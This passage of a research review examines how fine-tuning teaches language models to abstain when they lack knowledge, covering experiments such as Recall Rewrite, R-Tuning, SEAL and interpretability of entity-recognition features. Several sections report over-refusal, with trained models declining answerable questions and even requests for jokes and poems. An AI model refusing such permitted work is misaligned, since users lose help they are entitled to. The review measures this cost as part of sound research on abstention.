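|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Claim filtering | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
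| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

FLAME didn't help here. Its training answers are unchecked, and a 4-billion-parameter model gets a lot wrong when it writes from memory, so the model may have been trained on its own errors. The comparison also left out the original method's preference training.

With claim filtering, the model wrote almost as many true claims as before and about a third fewer false ones. It still attempted 497 of the 500 biographies, so it had learned to make fewer doubtful claims but not to abstain.

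Recall Rewrite roughly halved the number of true claims and removed more than three quarters of the false ones. Its FActScore of 76.4 is misleading because this version of the score counts an abstention as a perfectly true biography. A model that abstained on all 500 people would score 100. Recall Rewrite abstained on 252, and the biographies it did write average about 52.

The share of true claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2% after Recall Rewrite, mostly because the model abstained on harder cases. On the 248 people both models wrote about, the model trained on the original answers was right in about 49% of its claims, compared with 56% after Recall Rewrite. So about 12 of the 20 points come from abstaining, and about 8 from writing more accurately about the same people.

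The Recall Rewrite model abstained mostly on hard cases, as a model that knows its limits should. It abstained on 252 people, and the ordinary model answered on 248 of them. For 224 of those, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had come tenth in the Eurovision Song Contest. It was mostly right about only one of the 248, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

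The results on WildHalu were more mixed. The Recall Rewrite model abstained on 55 subjects, but the ordinary model was mostly right about eight of them. For example, all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about the drug Lovenox were true. The Recall Rewrite model could also still guess wrong. It said that Glaceon, a wingless Pokémon, has light blue wings.

### The same abstentions beside different answers

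Recall Rewrite both removes unknown claims from the answers and adds abstentions. The most informative experiment in *Stick to What You Know* held the abstentions fixed and varied only which knowledge-dependent claims stayed in the answers. All three training sets had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions. The first set kept only known claims, the second kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and the third kept only unknown claims.

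| Known share of retained factual claims | Claims per training answer | Abstentions on 500 biographies | Abstentions on 500 WildHalu subjects | True share of biography claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 97 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 45 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 22 | 39.1% |

The 302 abstentions make up about 15% of each training set, but the first model abstained on 43% of the biographies and the other two on less than 3%. The same number of abstentions had a large effect when the other training answers were ones the model could have given itself, and almost no effect when they weren't.

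A plausible explanation is that the model can learn from the first set to answer when the facts are familiar and abstain when they aren't. In the other two sets, questions about unfamiliar facts often have full, confident answers, so familiarity no longer predicts which response to give. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it can't confirm this explanation.

One confound is that the answers in the second and third sets contain fewer claims, because unknown claims are rarer than known ones. This probably isn't the main cause, since between the first two rows the number of claims falls by 16% while abstentions on biographies fall by 94%. The answers in those sets may also read oddly, because they leave out well-known facts and keep obscure ones. The test covers one small model and one dataset, with no run between 50% and 100% known claims. That range matters most in practice,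 because this model knew about 79% of the factual claims in the original answers.

The number of abstention examples also matters. With the normal Recall Rewrite filter, cutting these examples from 302 to 100 reduced the number of biographies on which the model abstained from 252 to 66. Together with the three abstentions after claim filtering, this suggests that familiar answers alone don't teach a model to abstain, though they seem to make abstention examples effective.

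### The price in over-refusal

UnknownBench mixes ordinary questions with an equal number of unanswerable ones, which rest on a false premise or mention something made up. The reported precision and recall imply the following abstention rates, with the model trained on the original human answers first and the Recall Rewrite model second.

| Type of unanswerable question | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
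|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real question with an invented noun | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite roughly doubled abstention on the answerable questions. Not all of these abstentions are strictly over-refusals, because a small model may not know the answer to an answerable question. Overall accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points on two of the three question types. It fell slightly on the false-premise type, because Recall Rewrite added more abstentions on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones.

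Some of the over-refusal comes from mistakes in the training data. GPT-5 mini sometimes wrote an abstention when much of the answer was left. In 114 of the 302 cases, the quiz had removed no more than a quarter of the knowledge-dependent claims, and in seven it had removed none. Even "Tell me a funny joke!" had an abstention as its training answer. The finished model declined 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. A rule against abstaining when no claims were removed would fix the clearest cases.

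### Where good instruction data did no harm

The evidence against expert answers is weaker for larger models. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 14B didn't become less truthful when trained on more LFRQA data. Its biography score rose from 41% with a tenth of the data to 50% with all of it, and its WildHalu score stayed at about 80%. Wu and colleagues suggest that fewer of the facts are unfamiliar to a stronger model. Removing the least familiar claims still helped, but with the full dataset it raised the biography score by about 5 points, compared with 20 for Llama.

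They also cite Zhao and colleagues (2024), who found that instruction fine-tuning didn't lower scores on benchmarks of factual knowledge. This suggests that models keep what they knew before fine-tuning, but the scores may not show whether a model has started to add doubtful details to long answers.

More instruction data doesn't seem to fix the problem either. *Stick to What You Know* includes a version of Qwen 3 4B fine-tuned on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction dataset. It did slightly better than the Open Assistant version on WildHalu and slightly worse on biographies, where it abstained once in 500 attempts. Alibaba's finished version abstained on 243 biographies, nearly as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but wrote 6,100 true claims to that model's 2,561. Its instruction data and later training stages were both different, so it's unclear from this comparison which of them taught it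 to abstain without losing so many facts.

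## Whether models carry an internal signal of what they do not know

A few hundred example abstentions in knowledge-aligned data were enough to make one small model abstain mostly where it should. Those examples couldn't cover everything the model didn't know, so the network probably already processed familiar and unfamiliar facts differently, and fine-tuning connected that difference to the words "I don't know". If so, developers only have to train the model to act on an existing signal, rather than supply the signal through the training data. There is good evidence for such a signal, although part of what looks like self-knowledge is the model detecting hard or odd questions.

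### A model grading its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. In one test, a model answered a question, then saw its answer again and had to label it (A) true or (B) false. P(True) was the probability the model gave to (A). Across trivia, arithmetic, story completion, maths word problems and code, the largest model's answers were right far more often when P(True) was above 50% than they were overall.

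Showing the model several of its own attempts first helped on short answers. Before judging whether James Monroe was the third US president, for example, it might see the answers Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and matched accuracy poorly. Replacing one of the options in a multiple-choice exam with "none of the above" also lowered accuracy, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

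The other test asked for a probability before the model had written any answer. Kadavath and colleagues called this P(IK), for "I know", and trained the models to produce it:

1. Sample 30 answers to a question.
2. If 20 are right and 10 wrong, put the question in the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".
3. Add a small output to the network that reads its state at the end of the question, and train the network to predict the label.

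After the models were trained on trivia, their scores also depended on information in the prompt. The largest model gave an 18% chance that it could answer which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The score rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

The score transferred unevenly to other tasks. This table gives its AUROC for the largest model, where 0.5 is chance.

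| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low scores to nearly everything. Its average squared error was 0.43, while answering "50%" every time would have given an error of 0.25. Training on more kinds of task fixed most of this and also helped on the maths problems, which were in neither training set. The failure to transfer is therefore partly due to narrow training.

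### Hard questions or missing facts

A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, to predict P(IK). The models had the same architecture but different pretraining data. Only A could answer 650 of the trivia test questions, and only B could answer 826 others. On the first group, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On the second, A's was 41% and B's was 48%. Each model was more confident about the questions it could answer, which general difficulty can't explain. But the gaps were only 5 and 7 points, so most of the score probably reflected difficulty.

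Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found even less sign of self-knowledge. They removed the answer options from the MMLU exam, so that models had to write their own answers. When asked how confident they were, the Llama and Mistral models gave poorly calibrated numbers, and stronger models were no better calibrated. Kapoor and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to predict whether its own answers were right, using answers graded right or wrong. Training on about 1,000 examples worked nearly as well as training on 20,000. Even their weakest fine-tuned model, Llama 2 7B, distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than the best model without this training.

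However, the fine-tuned models didn't seem to use any information about their own knowledge that other models lacked. Mistral 7B learned to predict which of Llama 2 7B's answers were correct more accurately than Llama 2 7B itself did. A probe (a small classifier) that used a model's frozen activations was no better than one that used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. The embeddings came from an unrelated model that has no access to what Llama has stored.

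In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so only the question could help predict the grade. Models trained this way did about as well as the frozen probe, but much worse than models trained on the real answers. So the fine-tuned models had learned which topics tend to produce wrong answers and how to check an answer against its question, both of which a better-informed outsider can also do.

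This hardly matters to a developer who only wants a warning that an answer may be wrong. It matters more for abstention, because a model that abstains on generally difficult questions, for example by writing "date unknown" for every medieval peasant, may miss its own particular gaps. Kapoor and colleagues' method also carried over to new subjects and from multiple-choice to written answers, while the frozen probe did not.

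### Questions that nobody can answer

Some tests of self-knowledge use questions with no available answer. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 1,032 of them, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and added 2,337 questions answerable from Wikipedia. They counted a reply as uncertain if part of it closely resembled a sentence from a list of admissions of uncertainty. On samples of 100 questions, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 75.5 for identifying the unanswerable ones, and two volunteers averaged 84.9. Instruction tuning helped. Vicuna, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, outscored the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model.

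Recognizing that a question is philosophical is a different skill from noticing that one has forgotten a date. The scoring even penalized the second skill, because it counted any doubt about an answerable question as a mistake. Yet GPT-4 answered only 43% of those questions correctly.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used less obvious questions in *Know2Guess*. They combined 960 items from public quiz datasets with 240 that have no supported answer, such as a question about the phase transition temperature of "alloy SI6-0113 in the Silver Materials Survey". They told nine open-weight models to answer or abstain on 1,080 of the items. These are the results for four of the models.

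| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34% | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48% | 6% | 92% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44% | 4% | 94% |

The counts behind Qwen3.5's percentages suggest that it was good at recognizing questions without answers but poor at recognizing when it didn't know the answer to a real one. Of the 867 answerable questions, it got 419 right and 399 wrong and abstained on 49. It therefore abstained on only 11% of the answerable questions it didn't get right, compared with 92% of the invented ones. Strict answer matching may have counted a few good answers as wrong, but that couldn't close the gap.

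The model may not have needed knowledge to spot the invented questions. Meng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the letters and words of 120 development questions. Without any factual knowledge, it separated the two kinds of test question with an AUROC of 0.98, helped by words such as "observatory" and "festival". The researchers accept that a high abstention rate on these questions doesn't establish self-knowledge.

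The wording of the instructions also mattered. A more compact version raised Llama 3 8B's abstention on unanswerable questions from 11% to 73% and lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 41% to 37%. The weights were the same in both runs, so under the original prompt the model must have been able to distinguish many of the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones by some cue, but answered them anyway.

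### Features that respond to familiar names

One way to rule out question type as an explanation is to ask the same question about different names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using Google's Gemma 2 models and questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

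Ferrando and colleagues then looked inside the network with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. The best features, in the middle layers, distinguished known from unknown names of all four kinds. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan". The features also classified most songs released after the models' training as unknown.

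The autoencoders came from the base model, so pretraining alone had produced these features. To see whether the chat version used them, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature to its activations at the name and the tokens that end the user's turn:

new activation = old activation + α × feature direction

where α sets the strength. Left alone, the chat model abstained when asked about Wilson Brown. With the known-name feature turned up, it invented facts about him. With the unknown-name feature turned up, it abstained on a famous basketball player. Over 100 questions about unknown names, turning up the unknown-name feature raised abstention to nearly 100% in the smaller Gemma model. Removing that direction from the weights made abstention much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

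These interventions are better evidence than a probe because changing the feature changed the model's behaviour, whereas a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. They also give the clearest evidence that the model learns to recognise names in pretraining and that chat fine-tuning connects this recognition to abstention. Ferrando and colleagues point out that Gemma 2's developers had included fine-tuning examples that encourage refusals. However, the added vectors were about twice as large as the activations, so turning a feature up shows more about what it can do than about what it usually does. The removal experiment is more informative about normal use.

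Some attention heads fetch facts about a name and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Turning up the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew it, which shows part of how the feature works.

A model that recognizes a name may still lack the fact it is asked for. It may be able to give LeBron James's birthday but not the name of his primary school. In the chat version of an earlier Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that responds to the whole question and is also active on news text about undisclosed causes. The feature separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, which is well above chance, but it would miss many errors.

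### When the push to answer wins

If recognizing a name suppresses abstention, models should be prone to hallucinate about half-familiar names, because they recognize the name and don't abstain but have no fact to give. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced hallucinations to misfiring name-recognition circuits. It investigates why a model answers even when it carries signs that it shouldn't.

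They looked at the moment before the first word of the reply, when the model has a score for every possible token, and computed

margin = highest score among tokens that begin an answer − highest score among tokens that begin an abstention

A positive margin means the model favors answering. For example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one unanswerable question and answered it. Across ten fine-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin correctly predicted 97.6% of the time whether the model would answer or abstain. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

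To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each attention head and feed-forward layer a gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates to close in one run and to open in another. Parts whose gates stayed open in the first run promote answering, and parts whose gates stayed closed in the second promote abstaining. In the median model, these two groups made up only about 5% of all parts. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining came later and were often too weak to overcome the tendency to answer.

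Amplifying the parts that favored abstaining by up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%. But it also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%, much as a stricter confidence threshold would. A small network that took each part's contribution as a separate input worked better. It decided correctly whether to answer 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and it declined only 13% of answerable questions, down from 32%. It also beat the margin by about 7 points on average on two datasets it hadn't trained on. The models therefore contained usable information that their first word didn't reflect.

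This account is convincing, but it covers a narrower failure than forgetting a fact. One of the three datasets contains questions with no definitive answer, and the questions in the other two come with a text that doesn't contain the answer. Nguyen and colleagues say they didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions. They also tested only fine-tuned models, so their results don't show whether the circuit forms in pretraining.

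### The same name in a different question

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) found what looks like the same failure in models' replies. They recombined pieces of real names and terms into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. They then asked models whether each one existed, what it meant, and when or where it originated. They counted any reply in which the model didn't abstain as a hallucination.

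Six open models hallucinated on 16% of questions about whether the thing existed and on 33% of questions about its meaning. Some models had a much wider gap on a sample of invented terms:

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

These models could apparently tell that a term was unfamiliar but still defined it when the question assumed it existed. Alternatively, the question "Does it actually exist?" may invite the answer no. Most models abstained more on invented things than on common real ones, so they weren't doubting everything, but that comparison averages over all the question types. The gap also isn't universal, since Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on about 29% of both kinds of question for invented events, places and works.

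Invented names are useful mainly as stand-ins for rare real ones, and the evidence that they work this way is moderately good. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention rates on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.76 with those on rare concepts and 0.32 with those on common ones.

### Facts that are stored but out of reach

So far, "the model doesn't know" has meant that it gets the question wrong. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that this can happen either because the fact is missing from the model's weights or because the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

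They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article text up to that fact and asked it to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. The fact counted as stored if most of the model's eight attempts at either task were right. It counted as known if the model could also answer four questions without the article, two in each direction, again with most attempts right.

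The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needs to pass only one test to count as stored but all four to count as known. But under the same definitions, the gap was far larger for rare facts than for popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-read articles and 99.5% from the most-read. It could directly recall 63% of the stored facts from the least-read articles and 85% of those from the most-read.

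Whether a question falls inside a model's knowledge boundary depends on how someone asks it and how long the model works on it. When Calderon and colleagues let reasoning models think before answering, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't directly recall, and only 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. A model that abstains at the first sign of difficulty would therefore refuse many questions it could have answered. It would do better to use its internal signal first to decide whether to think. Calderon and colleagues note that this requires recognizing that direct recall isn't enough.

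Reasoning before answering doesn't solve the problem of getting models to abstain when they don't know. In Jung and Gonen's tests, reasoning models generally made up more about things that don't exist than other models did. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-OSS 20B made up less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one.

### Does cleaner pretraining data sharpen the signal?

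None of these studies set out to test the effect of data curation. The closest is Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of models A and B, which they ran for another purpose. A appears to be the one pretrained on four copies of a high-quality dataset. B was pretrained on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After P(IK) training, A's AUROC for predicting which trivia questions it could answer was 0.863, and B's was 0.872.

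B, whose pretraining included plenty of ordinary web text, learned to predict its own successes just as well, so the cleaner data brought no visible advantage. B also had more questions that only it could answer, as one would expect from broader text. The comparison is weak because repetition and breadth changed along with quality, and each model had to predict a different set of successes. The training for P(IK) may also have evened out an earlier difference.

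Further training on specialist text has had mixed effects on models' behaviour. Jung and Gonen tested three specialised models and their general-purpose counterparts on invented terms from the specialised models' fields. Google's MedGemma hallucinated on 47% of questions, compared with 90% for Gemma 3 4B. The rate rose from 67% to 76% for BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral 7B, and from 64% to 90% for the legal model SaulLM. The three models differ in their data and training methods, and the test counts abstentions rather than measuring an internal signal. Still, two of the three hallucinated more often than their counterparts, which suggests that expert text doesn't reliably teach models where their knowledge of a field ends.

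## Training examples that mark the edge of the model's knowledge

A model with a usable signal of what it knows still has to learn to act on it. The most direct way to teach this is to quiz the model, then train it to answer "I don't know" to the questions it fails. Phi-4's developers did this with trivia, and Kang and colleagues' relabelled examples worked the same way.

Such data has to be curated separately for each model, because the right label depends on what that model knows. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with two questions in *Alignment for Honesty*. Their model correctly answers that Ashish Vaswani co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", but it credits Jacob Devlin with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which Kadavath and colleagues wrote. This model's training data should therefore pair the second question with "I don't know". A newer model may know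 both answers, and training it on the same label would teach it to refuse questions it can answer.

### Sorting questions by success rate

*R-Tuning* (2023) proposed an early version of the recipe: find the training questions that lie beyond the model's parametric knowledge, then train the model to decline those and answer the rest. Yang and colleagues applied a more careful version to Llama 2 Chat, using 8,000 TriviaQA questions:

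1. Ask the model each question ten times.
2. Divide the number of right answers by ten to get a success rate.
3. If the rate reaches a chosen threshold, use one of the model's own correct answers as the training answer.
4. If it doesn't, use a stock reply that apologises for not being able to answer.
5. Fine-tune the model on the result.

Suppose a model answers three questions correctly 9, 5 and 1 times in 10. At a threshold of 0.5, the first two keep their answers and the third gets "I don't know". At 0.7, the second also gets "I don't know", although the model knows no less than before. Yang and colleagues' main run used a threshold of 0.1, which would keep all three answers, and only questions the model got wrong all ten times were given "I don't know".

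The table shows the expected results of each threshold for 100 questions of each kind, assuming the finished model follows its labels perfectly and otherwise succeeds as often as before.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 140 | 60 | 100 | 38% | 27 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 10 | 200 | 5% | 27 |

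Going from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the hallucination rate from 38% to 5% but doesn't change the number of right answers minus wrong answers, because the model gets as many of the middle questions right as wrong. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which an editor can't learn from the training text.

Real models follow their labels only loosely. Yang and colleagues compared several versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on new TriviaQA questions. The original model answered 73.7% correctly.

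| Version | Abstains where neither it nor the original is right | Abstains where the original was right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows abstention, no training | 34% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Trained on answers to every question | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 48% | 10% | 71.3% |
| Threshold of 0.1, with hedges on shaky answers | 59% | 11% | 73.3% |
| Every try becomes an example | 68% | 16% | 68.9% |

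Accuracy here includes right answers given with an admission of doubt. The model in the second row is the important control. It was trained on the same 8,000 questions, but its training examples gave the official answer instead of an apology wherever the original model had failed, and it never learned to abstain.

The method in the last row uses no threshold. A question the model answered correctly in nine of ten tries appears nine times with a correct answer and once with "I don't know". The middle question appears five times with a correct answer and five times with "I don't know". This version abstained more often than the others, both when it should have and when it shouldn't have.

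### Why models start to decline what they know

Over-refusal can be much worse than this. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that the basic recipe lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 45% to 29% in one case. They attribute the over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data.

One problem arises when similar questions get opposite labels. A model correctly places Chicago O'Hare International Airport in Chicago, but it also places Chicago Rockford International Airport there, when that airport is in Rockford. The training data therefore pairs the first question with its answer and the second with "I don't know", although the network represents the two questions almost identically. Because the two examples train the model in opposite directions, it may end up declining the O'Hare question as well.

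Careless labelling adds more of these pairs. According to Zhu and colleagues, R-Tuning let the model answer each question only once. A question that the model gets right half the time is then effectively labelled at random, so two questions that the model knows equally well can easily get opposite labels.

The other conflict arises because the model changes while the labels stay fixed. For example, a model asked how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" may at first wrongly answer one, so the question is labelled "I don't know". Partway through training, the model may start to answer three, which is right, but the label still trains it to abstain. To measure such changes, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the multiple-choice questions it already answered best. Among questions where it had given the right option a probability below 50%, that probability rose for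 69%. Many of those rises may have been too small to change the answer, but the labels were going out of date.

To fix this, they compare the model before and after this short round of training and discard any failed question on which it improved. Of the remaining questions, they keep the known ones with the most consistent answers and the failed ones with the least consistent answers, which should leave fewer similar questions with opposite labels. They then fine-tune the original model on this smaller set.

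These are their results on TriviaQA, as percentages of all questions:

| Version | Llama 2 7B: right | Llama 2 7B: wrong | Llama 3 8B: right | Llama 3 8B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0 | 46.0 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| Prompt that allows abstention | 37.0 | 21.7 | 53.9 | 20.8 |
| Basic recipe | 41.3 | 18.3 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| Conflicting examples removed | 38.5 | 12.9 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

Zhu and colleagues designed their method to reduce over-refusal, but both models gave fewer right answers with it than with the basic recipe. It still scored higher because wrong answers fell by more than right answers did. For Llama 2, right answers minus wrong answers rose from 8 in the original model to 23 with the basic recipe and 26 with their method. For Llama 3, the difference stayed between 32 and 34 in all four versions. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the training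 had little or no benefit for Llama 3 on TriviaQA.

The mixture of examples may be part of the cause. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary answer, in both the basic recipe and their own. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) held the training set at 20,000 examples and varied this proportion. Right and wrong answers both became more common as the share of ordinary answers grew, so changing the mixture works much like moving a confidence threshold. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about facts that change over time, and also described finding the best ratio as an unsolved problem.

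Later training on ordinary question-answering data can undo what a model has learned about when to abstain. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) studied a related task in which each question comes with a text and the model should abstain if the text doesn't contain the answer. Training Llama 2 7B on unanswerable questions raised correct abstention from 58% to 84% but cut accuracy on answerable questions from 79% to 52%. Further training on ordinary questions brought accuracy back to 77%, but correct abstention fell to 21%, far below the original 58%. With a second stage that trained the model to follow every part of its instructions, accuracy reached 80% and correct abstention 93%. This worked on a task where the text either contained the needed information or didn't, which is a clearer boundary than the limit of what a model remembers.

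### Leaving out the questions in the middle

A developer can also leave doubtful cases out of the training set instead of labeling them. In the worked example, the developer would drop the question that the model answered correctly five times out of ten.

An and colleagues find such cases from the network's activations. They let the model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions, then train a linear probe to predict from its internal state which ones it got right. The probe amounts to a flat boundary in the space of activations, with questions the model should know on one side and the rest on the other. For a new question with internal state x, its distance from the boundary is

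distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where w and b are the weights and offset that the probe has learned. Near the boundary the probe is hardly better than chance, with an AUROC below 0.6. An and colleagues therefore keep only the quarter of questions farthest from it and fine-tune on those.

The evaluation combines two F1 scores, one for answering the questions the original model got right and one for abstaining on those it got wrong. For Qwen3 8B, the combined score on TriviaQA was 75.0 with R-Tuning and 77.6 with the filtered set. Training on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary gave 73.2, so the choice of examples matters, but the best and worst quarters differ by less than five points.

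An and colleagues also tried a simpler filter, which kept only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. It scored 76.2, almost half the improvement. This filter would remove all three questions in the worked example. Keeping only the farthest 6% of questions lowered the score to 68.1, which An and colleagues attributed to too little data.

### Grading knowledge instead of sorting it

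*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) keeps the doubtful questions but lets them count for less. The method samples S answers to each question, five in the experiments, and calls the share that are right the knowledge score. Each example then gets a weight in the training loss of

weight = (S × knowledge score + 1) / (S + 1)

With ten samples, the three questions in the worked example would have weights of 0.91, 0.55 and 0.18. None of them would get the special "I don't know" token, which is added after the true answer only when a question has a score of zero. The trained model therefore answers every question and flags some of its answers as doubtful. A developer who wants it to abstain can hide the flagged answers.

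The measured knowledge score depends on how the answers are marked. When Llama 3.2 3B was tested on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 88% of questions scored zero under exact matching, compared with 67% when a language model judged the answers. The judge's marks agreed with a human marker's on 94% of answers, compared with 71% for exact matching. Exact matching thus trains the model to flag right answers as uncertain when they are worded differently from the reference answer. The finished model flagged 49% of its right answers on MedQA when trained with labels from exact matching, and 22% when trained with labels from the judge.

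The paper reports large improvements over R-Tuning in how many right answers the model flags. It doesn't give the share of wrong answers flagged, but readers can infer it from the other figures.

| Test | Method | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | R-Tuning | 50% | about 90% |
| HaluEval | Knowledge-weighted | 11% | about 56% |
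| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | about 90% |
| MedQA | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | about 51% |
| SciQ (school science) | R-Tuning | 44% | about 74% |
| SciQ | Knowledge-weighted | 4% | about 22% |

The weighted model raises far fewer false alarms but also misses many more errors. This is still an improvement on HaluEval and MedQA, because the gap between the two columns widens. On SciQ, the gap shrinks from about 30 points to 18, so much of the apparent gain comes from flagging less often.

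Most of the difference came from choosing more carefully which questions to mark, and the rest came from the weights. When every example had the same weight, the model flagged 22% of its right answers on HaluEval, compared with 11% for the weighted version and 50% for R-Tuning.

SEAL, short for selective abstention learning, grades knowledge one token at a time. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, add a rejection token to the model's vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning puts the whole target probability on the correct next token. SEAL moves a share α of it to the rejection token when the model favours something else:

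α = 0.5 × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the model's favourite token)

Suppose the question is who first walked on the moon, and the model gives "Neil" a probability of 0.1 and "Yuri" 0.4. Then α is 0.375, so the target becomes 62.5% "Neil" and 37.5% rejection. If "Neil" already has the highest probability, α is zero, and an extra penalty discourages rejection.

Huang and colleagues mainly use the token to steer answers away from doubtful wording. The model compares several possible continuations and lowers the scores of those where rejection looks likely, but it still answers every question. With this method, Llama 3 8B got 39.0% on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known people and works, compared with 32.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its biographies had a FActScore of 29.8, compared with 25.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.1 for the base model.

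The token can also trigger abstention, where the model drops its draft and writes a refusal as soon as it produces the token. Huang and colleagues tested the token on 500 PopQA questions, half of which the model knew. Its probability was below 0.1 for 75% of the known questions, and it was among the three most likely tokens for 78% of the unknown ones. They report that SEAL beat R-Tuning both at answering known questions and at declining unknown ones. But moving more of the target probability to rejection still made the model better at declining unknown questions and worse at answering known ones.

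### Labels without an answer key

All these methods need the right answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tried to do without them. They had a model answer each question once and averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in its answer. For the questions with the lowest averages, they made "I'm not sure" the training answer. For the rest, they kept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

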